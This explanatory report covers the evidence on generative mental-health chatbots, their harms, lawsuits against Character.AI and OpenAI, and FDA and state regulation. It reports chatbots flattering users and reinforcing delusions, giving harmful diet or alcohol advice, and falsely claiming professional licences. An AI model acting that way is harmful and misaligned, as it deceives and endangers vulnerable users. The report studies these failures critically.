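Smartphone apps have a pooled effect size of 0.28 for depression, about half of Therabot's 0.58, but part of that gap comes from the control groups. The app trials mix waitlists with placebos and other active controls, which lower the average. Neither kind of tool has done much better than active controls. Limbic Care did about as well as the workbook it was compared with, and purpose-built digital programs improved symptoms only slightly more than popular self-help material from the internet.

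There is stronger evidence that generative chatbots hold people's attention. In the randomized Limbic Care trial, people used the chatbot app more than a workbook, and the gap widened over the six weeks. By the last week they were opening the app five times as often. Longer treatment might eventually show a benefit if more use brought better results. But use and improvement were only weakly linked in app trials, and in this trial almost four times the use brought no extra improvement. Holding attention may matter more for people who would otherwise have abandoned an app on the first day, and who rarely take part in trials.

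None of these was a randomized trial comparing a generative chatbot with an ordinary mental health app, or a course of treatment with a chatbot to one with a therapist, so chatbots could be better than apps, worse than therapists, or about equal to both. The evidence is weakest for people with severe illness, since the studies of Ash, Limbic Care and the DBT chatbot all excluded people at risk of suicide. In a review that covered general-purpose models in clinical settings, Leung and colleagues found only 10 studies on supporting treatment and judged the evidence too uncertain for routine use without supervision.

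A trial comparing a chatbot directly with an app would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,600 in each to detect an advantage of 0.1. It would also have to be run and published quickly, before newer models replace the one it tests. Therabot's trial used Falcon and Llama 2, and Kuta and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o in the winter of 2024 to 2025 but published in April 2026. Newer models may give better treatment or may only write more convincing replies, and a trial of an older model can't show which.

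## What harms came with open-ended conversation?

Mental health apps usually do harm by failing to help. An app might offer a breathing exercise to someone who needs a doctor, or send a cheerful reminder to someone who is grieving. Generative chatbots can fail in the same ways, and can also agree with a delusion, encourage self-harm over a long conversation, make up facts, or falsely claim to hold a professional license.

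Several of the main chatbot trials excluded people at risk of suicide, so they provide little evidence about the worst of these failures. Most of the evidence comes from users' own accounts, lawsuits and tests of models' replies.

### Tessa before and after an upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a scripted chatbot called Tessa that taught people at risk of eating disorders about body image. Psychologists had designed it, and in a randomized trial of about 700 women, those who used Tessa had a greater reduction in worries about weight and shape than those on a waitlist. In the spring of 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its helpline, which staff and volunteers answered, but keep Tessa.

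That May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its replies. The chatbot had suggested that she lose weight by counting calories and weighing herself regularly. This is ordinary diet advice, but it can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

Michiel Rauws, chief executive of Cass, which ran the software, said an upgrade had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. NEDA said it had not approved the change. The public was therefore using a different product from the one in the trial, although it had the same name.

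A list of banned words would probably not have stopped the advice, because the danger came from who received it. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki et al., 2026) describes safety software that other researchers designed in response to Tessa. The software combines fixed rules with language-model filters.

### Why chatbots agree too much

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from training. After a model has learned to predict text, people rate or compare its replies, and software adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. People often like being agreed with, so this process can reward agreement as well as accuracy.

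In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings. According to GAO, there is no universal way to turn off sycophancy. Users can change their settings or prompts, and companies can adjust a model's instructions and the signals that reward it in training.

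Some agreement is good practice in therapy. If a patient says that everyone would be better off without them, a therapist accepts that the patient feels like a burden but not that the statement is true. The two clinicians who worked with Lyu and colleagues applied this distinction to conversations about self-harm and disordered eating, with the rule that a reply may always validate the emotion but must never affirm the behavior. A sycophantic model tends to affirm the behavior as well as validate the emotion.

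### What a long conversation changes

A language model's input includes the conversation so far, so its earlier replies influence the next one. Suppose a user writes that the neighbors seem to be watching the house, and the chatbot replies that the worry makes sense. The user takes this as an outside opinion and returns with a firmer claim. The input now contains both that claim and the chatbot's earlier agreement, which makes further agreement more likely. Diel and colleagues describe a paper that calls this loop "bi-directional belief amplification".

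Long conversations would be riskier even without the loop, because they contain more replies. If each reply had an independent 1 in 500 chance of being seriously wrong, the chance of at least one such reply would be about 2% in a conversation with 10 replies, 10% with 50 and 63% with 500. Real failures are not independent. If one bad reply makes another more likely, failures will cluster in fewer conversations but do more damage in each.

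OpenAI published a blog post about people in crisis on the day in August 2025 when the parents of a teenager sued it over his death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer.

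### Tests of unsafe replies

In 2025 Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, and colleagues tested GPT-4o and other models that are now old. They gave the models short descriptions of people with different disorders, then asked questions from stigma surveys, such as how willing the model would be to work closely with the person. The answers showed more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression. The researchers also tested how the models replied to delusions and hints of suicidal thoughts, and the one-in-five rate of inappropriate replies that Golden and Aboujaoude cite comes from those tests.

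In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues (2026) tested a talking avatar that also ran on GPT-4o. Two licensed psychotherapists followed scripts for 12 scenarios about suicide and substance use, and two others rated the replies. Seven of the 24 rated conversations (29%) contained replies that a rater judged critical, meaning potentially harmful, and three (12.5%) contained highly critical ones. When a user who claimed to be underage asked about getting alcohol for a birthday, the avatar suggested that the user's parents or an 18-year-old sister could buy it.

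With so few conversations, the true rate of critical replies could be anywhere from 15% to 49%. The raters also disagreed about what was dangerous. They gave the same score on only 13 of 60 items, and they never both rated the same scenario as critical. The two therapists who held the conversations reported no risky information. If trained professionals can miss a harmful reply during a conversation, a distressed user may miss it too.

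Newer tests still find failures. A 2026 study of crisis handling by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, cited by Lyu and colleagues, collected replies from five models. It found that widely deployed systems make mistakes in conversations close to a crisis, and that built-in safety layers do not reliably catch harmful replies. In Google DeepMind's October 2026 study of psychiatric interviews, the small Gemini model still missed about one in eight simulated emergencies after special training. Most of these studies used different prompts and scoring, so their results don't show how fast models have improved.

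Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on the mental health harms of generative chatbots. Of the 29 papers on mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented cases. Chatbots generally gave adequate safety information when asked about suicide, but they sometimes overestimated or underestimated how serious a case was. Results varied widely between products.

Such tests may understate the danger because they usually start a new chat, while replies tend to get worse after several messages. They may also overstate it, since real users can recognize bad advice and ignore it. The one survey in this group suggested that regular users rarely encountered harmful content.

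### Delusions and dependence

Journalists and some clinicians use "AI psychosis" for cases in which someone develops delusions, or existing ones worsen, during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis. Only seven of the papers that Diel and colleagues reviewed focused on it, and six of those were theoretical. In the seventh, Yeung and colleagues simulated users whose delusions grew stronger over a conversation. All the chatbots they tested reinforced the delusions to some degree, and more so when the user only hinted at the belief. A chatbot may also become part of a delusion, for example if the user believes it is sending them secret messages.

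Emotional dependence has been studied more, but the research mostly measures associations. Lonely, anxious and depressed people are more likely to report signs of dependence on a chatbot, such as craving it or neglecting other things. In a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence but not the reverse, which suggests that the distress often comes first. In a randomized trial with 981 participants, the assigned type of use made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

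Withdrawing a product can also harm users who depend on it. When the companion chatbot Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion in another chatbot.

### The lawsuits

The first prominent lawsuit over a death concerned Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged, among other things, that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed psychotherapist.

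Character.AI argued that the chatbot's replies were protected speech, like the music, films and video games in earlier lawsuits that courts had dismissed. It also argued that product liability law, which can hold a maker responsible for a defective product, does not apply to a service. A slide presentation from George Mason University (2026) quotes both arguments. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in 2025. The family settled the case through mediation, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

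Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes significant revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

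The number of lawsuits against OpenAI is still growing. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and deepened his hopelessness (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025).

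In February 2026, a California court coordinated 12 product liability cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Some were brought by people who survived. Tech Justice Law (2026), a law group that represents some of the plaintiffs, describes two who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis and that they are now recovering.

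The table shows some of the main cases.

| Who sued | What they allege | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia | Character.AI's chatbot contributed to her son's suicide | Settled |
| Parents of Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT gave harmful information and deepened his despair | Pending in San Francisco |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams, 83 | ChatGPT intensified her son's delusions before he killed her and himself | Pending in California state court |
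| Estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg | ChatGPT fed the delusions that led to both deaths | Pending in federal court |
| Family of Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT led him into bleak philosophical conversations before his suicide | Filed in October 2026 in San Francisco |
| Eight US states | OpenAI misled the public about safety | Filed in October 2026 |

Early rulings have mostly concerned whether cases may go ahead. In the Soelberg case, OpenAI argued that the federal suit should end because the family had also sued in state court. The judge rejected that argument in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not address whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

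In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, as Character.AI argued about its own chatbot. The families argue that ChatGPT is a product with design defects, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. If the court agrees, the families can use the stricter standards of product liability law. Otherwise they will depend more on showing that OpenAI was negligent.

The states' main claim is different. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. The safety claim may be easier to prove, because a state can try to show that OpenAI misled the public without proving why any particular person died.

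### What the companies said and changed

In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its protections. Those two claims could be true even if his parents' allegations are too, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give harmful replies in between. His parents also argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

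OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and updated its model the next month to respond better to people in distress. In OpenAI's own tests, the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. Diel and colleagues write that early independent analyses still found risks. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025.

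The Habib case will test whether OpenAI's changes were enough. The family says Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, about five months after the update, and that the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. OpenAI may dispute this account, and the court has not yet ruled on it.

Stricter safeguards also have drawbacks. Lyu and colleagues built a filter that checks each reply against the clinicians' rules. When the filter could not establish a fact, it assumed the more dangerous possibility. The researchers tested it on replies from Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, to 500 harmless or borderline health questions. After they revised the rules and the instructions for extracting facts, the share of replies the filter blocked rose from 6% (30 replies) to 16% (80). When the filter blocks a reply, the user gets a stock message instead, much as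 they might from a scripted chatbot.

Using a language model as the judge caused other mistakes. It raised fewer false crisis alarms than the filter did (28.4% versus 48.1%), but it marked 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it answered correctly for 54 of those 55.

### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

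The 33 lawsuits cannot show that chatbots have raised the suicide rate, because a person who dies after confiding in a chatbot might have died anyway. OpenAI's estimate of how many users were in severe distress implies that ChatGPT had roughly 700 million users in 2025. The WHO estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about nine per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 63,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have written to it about their feelings.

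Individual cases cannot show that chatbots are harmless either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, about 630 more people would die each year, and individual cases would not reveal the increase. A 1% reduction would prevent about as many deaths, but no one would know who had been saved. These figures are rough, partly because ChatGPT's users differ in age and country from the world's population.

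Researchers cannot ethically assign people to use a chatbot expected to harm them. Diel and colleagues found no randomized trial designed to test whether chatbots harm mental health. They recommend studying the chat histories of people who used chatbots and had delusional episodes. Chatbot companies hold most of these records.

Courts address a narrower question than epidemiologists do. In a California civil case, a family generally has to show that the company's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in a death, but not that it was the only cause. Chat logs are unusually good evidence for part of this claim because they preserve the exact words and time of each reply, which a therapist's notes rarely do. A jury can see from the logs that a reply was dangerous, but it still has to judge how much the reply influenced someone who may also have been ill, isolated or in conflict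 with others.

Many users say chatbots help them. In a 2024 study, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, and it probably missed people with worse experiences because it covered only current users. It is no better than the lawsuits as proof of cause, but it is a reason to be cautious about simply cutting off people in distress from chatbots. Diel and colleagues deliberately left out papers about benefits and warn against reading their review as evidence that the risks outweigh the benefits.

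## How does United States device law treat apps and generative chatbots?

The FDA did not review ChatGPT or Character.AI's chatbots before their release, because their makers did not offer them as treatments. Whether software is a medical device under American law depends mainly on its intended use, which the FDA judges largely from the maker's claims. A medical device is a product intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, though the same chatbot sold as a way to unwind after work probably wouldn't be.

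### Three levels of oversight

In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA also does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk software that meets the definition, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gave an example of an app at each regulatory level at a November 2025 hearing on generative AI and mental health.

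| How the FDA treats it | Example |
|---|---|
| Not a device | Daily motivational tips to reduce stress |
| A device, but the FDA does not enforce the requirements | A "Skill of the Day" that helps people diagnosed with anxiety keep up their coping skills |
| A device that needs review before sale | Computerized behavioral therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside a clinician's care |

The FDA has published other examples of software it does not actively regulate, such as motivational messages for smokers trying to quit and checklists that turn symptoms into a list of possible conditions. Developers can build all of these from fixed content, so the FDA can tell in advance what the software will do.

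A generative chatbot is harder to classify because one conversation can include something from every row of the table. A user might ask for a tip on handling stress, mention an anxiety diagnosis, ask for a coping skill and then work through a frightening thought with the chatbot, as in CBT. The law classifies the chatbot by what its maker intended, which may have been only to offer stress tips.

### How wording moves a product across the line

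In its *General Wellness* guidance (2026), reissued on January 6, the FDA says it does not intend to examine a low-risk product if its maker offers it only for general wellness. The table applies the guidance's sample claims to an imaginary app that combines breathing exercises with a log of sleep and exercise.

| What the maker claims | Result |
|---|---|
| The app helps users manage stress | A wellness claim |
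| Tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with" anxiety | A wellness claim, although it names a condition |
| The app helps treat an anxiety disorder | A treatment claim, which falls outside the wellness policy |

The company could move from one row to another without changing its code. The claim about living well with anxiety is allowed only because experts generally accept that a healthy lifestyle helps, and the company has to stay close to that cautious wording.

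These rules give companies a reason to make modest claims. A company needs the FDA's permission to advertise its app as a treatment for anxiety, even if it has run a good trial, but it can sell an app that promises less stress without running any trial. This helps explain why well over 99% of public mental health apps present themselves as well-being products. The FDA notes in the guidance that falling under the wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

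A wellness claim is not enough if the product is risky. The FDA asks whether the product pierces the skin, is an implant, or involves "an intervention or technology" that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. A laser marketed as making users more confident about their looks fails this test because lasers can burn skin and eyes. The other examples of risky products are also physical, such as sunlamps and devices that stimulate the brain with electricity.

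The FDA could argue that open-ended conversation with a distressed person is a technology of this kind, but it has not done so in the guidance. None of the nine worked examples is a chatbot. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) describes the revision as keeping the old framework but loosening it for wearable sensors.

Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot that recommended counting calories, shows a weakness in sorting products by their makers' claims. The FDA counts encouraging healthy eating and helping with weight loss as wellness uses, and one of its examples is a food diary that warns users about unhealthy eating. But people with eating disorders can use these products too, whatever the makers claim.

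### How apps won clearance

A company that wants to claim its software treats a disorder usually needs marketing authorization from the FDA. If the software is a new type of device with low or moderate risk, the company can use the De Novo pathway, in which the FDA reviews the device and sets rules for others like it. Makers of later devices can use a shorter process, 510(k) clearance, by showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

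In 2017, the FDA authorized Pear Therapeutics' reSET, for substance use disorder, through the De Novo pathway. This created a category called computerized behavioral therapy devices for psychiatric disorders, whose requirements include clinical data, software testing, a hazard analysis, and labels for patients and clinicians. The table lists reSET and some of the main authorizations since.

| Product | Authorized use | Year |
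|---|---|---|
| reSET | Substance use disorder | 2017 |
| Somryst | Chronic insomnia | 2020 |
| EndeavorRx | Attention problems in children with ADHD | 2020 |
| Rejoyn | Symptoms of major depression, in adults taking antidepressants | 2024 |
| MamaLift Plus | Mild to moderate postpartum depression | 2024 |
| SleepioRx | Chronic insomnia | 2024 |
| LumosityRx | Attention problems in adults with ADHD | 2025 |
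| Motivista | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia | 2026 |

All of these products use prepared lessons, exercises or games, and most are for use alongside other care. Click Therapeutics, Rejoyn's original developer, describes it as the first prescription digital therapeutic cleared for symptoms of major depression and says it is only for patients aged 22 and older under a clinician's care. MamaLift Plus, an eight-week program, has the same age limit and also requires a clinician, according to Medical Device Network. SleepioRx is likewise for use in addition to patients' usual treatment, according to Medtech Insight's *Big Health Gets Good Night Sleep With FDA Approval*.

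These apps filled gaps in care. BioWorld reported that when the FDA authorized Somryst, the United States had about 500 therapists certified to provide CBT for insomnia for some 30 million people with chronic insomnia.

Companies have backed their FDA applications with fairly large trials. *FDA Clears Prescription Digital Therapeutic LumosityRx for Adults with ADHD* (Halsey, 2025) describes a program for people aged 22 to 55, and pharmaphorum's *Scoop* reports that its clearance rested on a trial of 560 adults who were not taking ADHD medication.

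### What Motivista had to show

The FDA's summary of its Motivista review details the evidence that an app needs. Motivista, also from Click Therapeutics, is a 16-week program of 44 lessons, 17 goals and daily check-ins. It addresses negative symptoms of schizophrenia, which include a loss of motivation and pleasure. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the agency received the application on December 16, 2025, and cleared the app on July 30, 2026.

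The FDA (2026) based its decision mainly on a trial of 457 people with stable schizophrenia. Researchers randomly assigned them to Motivista or a control app that also offered lessons and check-ins, without telling them which app they had or what the trial was testing. Interviewers rated participants' motivation and pleasure on a nine-item scale.

| | Motivista | Control app |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement after 16 weeks | 6.8 points | 4.2 points |
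| Days on which participants used the app | 61% | 72% |
| Participants who reported suicidal thoughts or behavior | 7 | 4 |

Motivista's advantage was 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.0), a standardized effect size of about 0.36. Participants using the control app, which provided no active treatment, improved more than 60% as much as those using Motivista. The control group also used its app on more days, so Motivista's benefit did not come from more frequent use. The suicide figures are too small to show a difference between the groups.

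The trial was much more demanding than Therabot's, which compared the chatbot only with a waitlist. It also had about four times as many participants as the trial in which Pear's schizophrenia app did no better than a sham app.

The FDA cleared Motivista as substantially equivalent to Rejoyn, even though Rejoyn treats depression with a six-week program of CBT lessons and a memory task involving faces. The agency decided that the differences raised no new questions about safety or effectiveness. A company would find this harder to argue for a generative chatbot, which could produce sentences no reviewer had read. The first such chatbot would therefore probably have to be authorized through De Novo or a stricter process. Competitors could then try to show that their own chatbots were equivalent to it.

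Some critics think the FDA has already been too lenient with apps. According to the FDA's summary of the 2025 hearing, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said the agency had cleared digital devices on limited evidence. Others think the clearance process keeps good products off the market. An expert quoted in Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026) called it "just not built for software" and said it discouraged companies from trying.

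### Medicare payment for cleared software

Pear went bankrupt before Medicare had a routine way to pay for its products. According to Guerrieri's presentation, a new rule in 2025 let Medicare pay clinicians for using computerized behavioral therapy devices that the FDA has authorized. Clinicians have separate billing codes for supplying the software and for the time they spend managing its use. Medicare proposed extending coverage to more kinds of mental health device in 2026.

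The codes apply only to authorized devices, not to chatbots sold as wellness products. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, told the hearing that insurers tended to favor cleared prescription products and did not yet cover conversational tools that work on their own. Unlike wellness status, authorization thus lets a company claim that its product treats a disorder and gives it a better chance of payment for that treatment.

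OpenAI needs neither for ChatGPT, which earns money without any claim about depression.

### No authorized chatbot, and millions of users

By November 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. A year later, it had still not authorized any mental health chatbot, according to GAO.

The FDA does not object to conversation itself. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, describes UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in 2025 that uses a voice agent to talk with patients. However, UpDoc's AI has a limited role, whereas a therapy chatbot's conversation is the treatment.

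Unlike the makers of products that have applied and failed, the makers of general-purpose chatbots have not had to apply, because they don't claim to treat mental illness. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start of the 2025 hearing that it would cover devices intended for mental health conditions, not widely available AI tools. The hearing therefore left out the chatbots that most people use for support.

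Several speakers wanted the FDA to look at those products too. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin said many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, and asked the agency to act against such claims. Sneha Dave, who runs the advocacy group Generation Patient, urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices because many teenagers and young adults use them for support.

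The FDA expects a wellness product's labels, advertising and other claims to users to match its stated purpose. A generative chatbot might tell a user that it can treat depression when its maker states the opposite on its website. The wellness guidance does not explain whether such a reply would count as the maker's claim. This question did not come up with fixed apps, because their makers write all the claims.

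### Should wellness rules cover chatbots?

Thomas Hull, a clinical psychologist at Slingshot AI, defended the current wellness rules at the hearing. He said the company's chatbot, Ash, supports people with stress and relationship problems. He argued that people were turning to generative AI because they could not get care, and that a well-designed product could help them at low risk. He also argued that the FDA's existing framework already dealt with the main risks, so overly prescriptive new rules were unnecessary. When John Torous, a committee member, asked how users would know that Ash was not medical care, Hull said the app repeatedly told them that it could not diagnose them and that they should also have professional care.

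Diana Zuckerman, president of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research, said the FDA's distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices was flawed because the categories overlap. A vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that warnings would help, since people who avoid therapy are unlikely to follow advice to see a therapist.

Slingshot's own study of Ash gives each of them some support. Most participants had more than everyday stress, and about 1% of sessions were flagged as possible crises, which would mean about 10,000 in every million. But clinicians judged that Ash had handled all the flagged sessions appropriately, which supports Hull's argument that good design can manage the risk.

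Zuckerman's objection seems stronger as a criticism of the rules, because Hull's evidence concerns one product whose developers chose to build and test safeguards. The wellness policy also covers developers who don't, since it doesn't require them to show the FDA any tests before release. A breathing app can do without such tests because its exercises stay the same when the user's condition gets worse, but a chatbot responds to a user's crisis and can worsen it.

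Requiring authorization for every supportive chatbot would also have drawbacks. Small companies might give up, as Woebot's maker did with its app, and their users might switch to general-purpose chatbots. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, warned the committee against rules that would tie each product to a single diagnosis or require a prescription, partly because so many people already use unregulated models. Abrams said that once the FDA authorizes a product that works without a clinician, its maker may use that authorization to defend itself when harmed users seek compensation.

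The advisers asked for precise definitions to separate therapy from wellness and stronger evidence for products that offer treatment. The wellness guidance that the FDA issued two months later did not provide definitions for chatbots. In August 2026 the agency published a nonbinding discussion paper on generative AI devices. State legislatures have begun to pass their own laws on AI therapy.

### A supervised trial run in Medicare

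The FDA also has a limited pilot for products that do offer treatment. TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) lets selected companies supply devices to some Medicare patients before authorization. The pilot depends on ACCESS, a 10-year Medicare program that makes recurring payments to providers for managing chronic conditions and ties those payments to patients' results. The FDA (2026) announced that the first group of ACCESS providers started in July 2026.

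The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits participation to companies based in the United States whose devices treat a condition ACCESS covers, such as depression or anxiety. Patients must use the device under a clinician's supervision, and the device must not have the potential for serious risk. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, including behavioral health. Companies cannot use the pilot to sell their devices to anyone outside ACCESS.

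By August 21, 2026, the FDA had chosen four companies for its digital device pilot, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Dexcom and Cadence make products for metabolic health and high blood pressure. Limbic and SonderMind offer mental health care.

| | Limbic's Unpacked | SonderMind's app |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | An AI voice agent delivers CBT by telephone | A smartphone app supports patients alongside therapy or medication |
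| Patients | Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety | Adults aged 22 and older with moderate depression or anxiety |
| Who is excluded | People with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80 | People with suicidal thoughts, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder |

MedTech Dive reports the exclusions for SonderMind, and Innolitics reports those for Limbic. The exclusions make both products safer to test but leave out many people with serious depression, who often have suicidal thoughts.

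Unpacked is the closest thing in American health care to a generative chatbot working as a therapist with the regulator's knowledge. Patients have scheduled 20-minute calls and can also phone at any hour. They can use any telephone, including a landline, which helps older people without a smartphone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic set up its own medical group, whose clinicians review each patient's progress and sessions, receive safety alerts during calls, and can change the treatment or take over.

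How well this works depends partly on the alerts. Innolitics cites a published test in which Limbic's detector of suicide risk and threats to others had an F1 score of 0.69, which combines the share of risky messages the software catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss about three in ten risky messages. The share of patients missed should be lower, because someone in danger will often send more than one such message and clinicians review sessions afterward. The version of the detector in Unpacked may also be better.

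Supervision also depends on staffing. At the 2025 hearing, one adviser asked how regulators could stop a company from claiming to keep a human in charge while employing too few people to do the job. Chase Chick, who runs the AI company Gray Sky AI, replied that the rules must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. TEMPO's published rules require supervision but set no minimum number of clinicians per patient.

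### What the pilot can establish

The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of these devices for their uses in the pilot. Innolitics goes too far in concluding that the FDA must have found enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market. Applicants must provide data showing that their device is adequately safe and supporting a "reasonable expectation" of benefit, which is a lower standard than Motivista had to meet. Limbic submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies. Its best-known study compared single text sessions with volunteers, which are quite different from a course of telephone treatment for people on Medicare.

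Companies in the pilot must collect and report data on how their devices perform. The FDA suggests that they propose performance goals, a plan for analyzing the results, and a schedule for reporting harms and new risks, such as every six months. It expects them to eventually apply for marketing authorization, using these data and any others they need. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, providers must get "enhanced consent" from patients who use a device in the pilot. The FDA may separately waive its usual research rules on informed consent and ethics review.

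Such data should be useful for finding harms and learning whether older patients keep answering the phone. They will be weaker evidence that the treatment works unless a company adds a comparison group. For example, Therabot's waitlist group would have met the target without any treatment if a company had set it at an average fall of four points on the PHQ-9 over eight weeks.

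## What have states, other countries and privacy law required?

The FDA regulates products, while American states regulate the people who treat patients. A therapist generally needs a license from the state where the patient is. The licensing board can discipline a therapist who harms a patient, and the patient can sue. Therapists must keep what patients tell them confidential. A federal privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), limits what most clinicians, insurers and their contractors may do with health records.

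Telehealth left these duties in place because a licensed clinician was still on the call. Apps removed the clinician, but few people would mistake an app that teaches breathing exercises for a psychologist. A generative chatbot can talk like a clinician and even claim to be one, but it has no license that could be revoked and no duty of confidentiality.

Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*, describes how a Pennsylvania state investigator posed as a patient on Character.AI and talked to a character called Emilie. The chatbot presented itself as a psychiatrist, gave a license number that the state says is invalid and offered to assess whether medication might help. In May 2026 the state sued Character.AI for practicing medicine without a license, under a law that long predates chatbots. Texas's attorney general had already opened an investigation of Character.AI and Meta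 under consumer protection law. These older laws are easier to use when a chatbot makes a false claim than when it acts like a therapist without saying that it is one.

### Bans on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 1, 2025, forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes if they take full responsibility for the output. Patients must agree in writing before software records or transcribes a session, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. The professional must approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold a therapeutic conversation with a client, or "detect emotions or mental states".

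The last prohibition could rule out safety tools. Therabot used classifiers to check for suicidal intent, and Limbic's referral chatbot alerts clinicians to acute risk. An Illinois therapist who used either would seem to break the law, although both tools help bring in a human when a user is in danger. The act has no exception for research or FDA-authorized software. Limbic's telephone therapist, which is part of the FDA's Medicare pilot, also appears to be illegal in Illinois unless a court finds that federal law overrides the ban.

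The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) took effect a month earlier and focuses on AI companies. They may not claim that a chatbot can provide professional mental health care, or knowingly program it to make that claim. This partly settles whether a chatbot's own words count as its maker's claims, which the FDA's wellness guidance leaves open. But a company could still argue that it did not know its chatbot would invent a license. Nevada also bans systems "specifically programmed" to do what would be professional care if a person did it. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks, and must check any notes it writes. Public schools may not use it to do the mental health work of counselors, psychologists or social workers.

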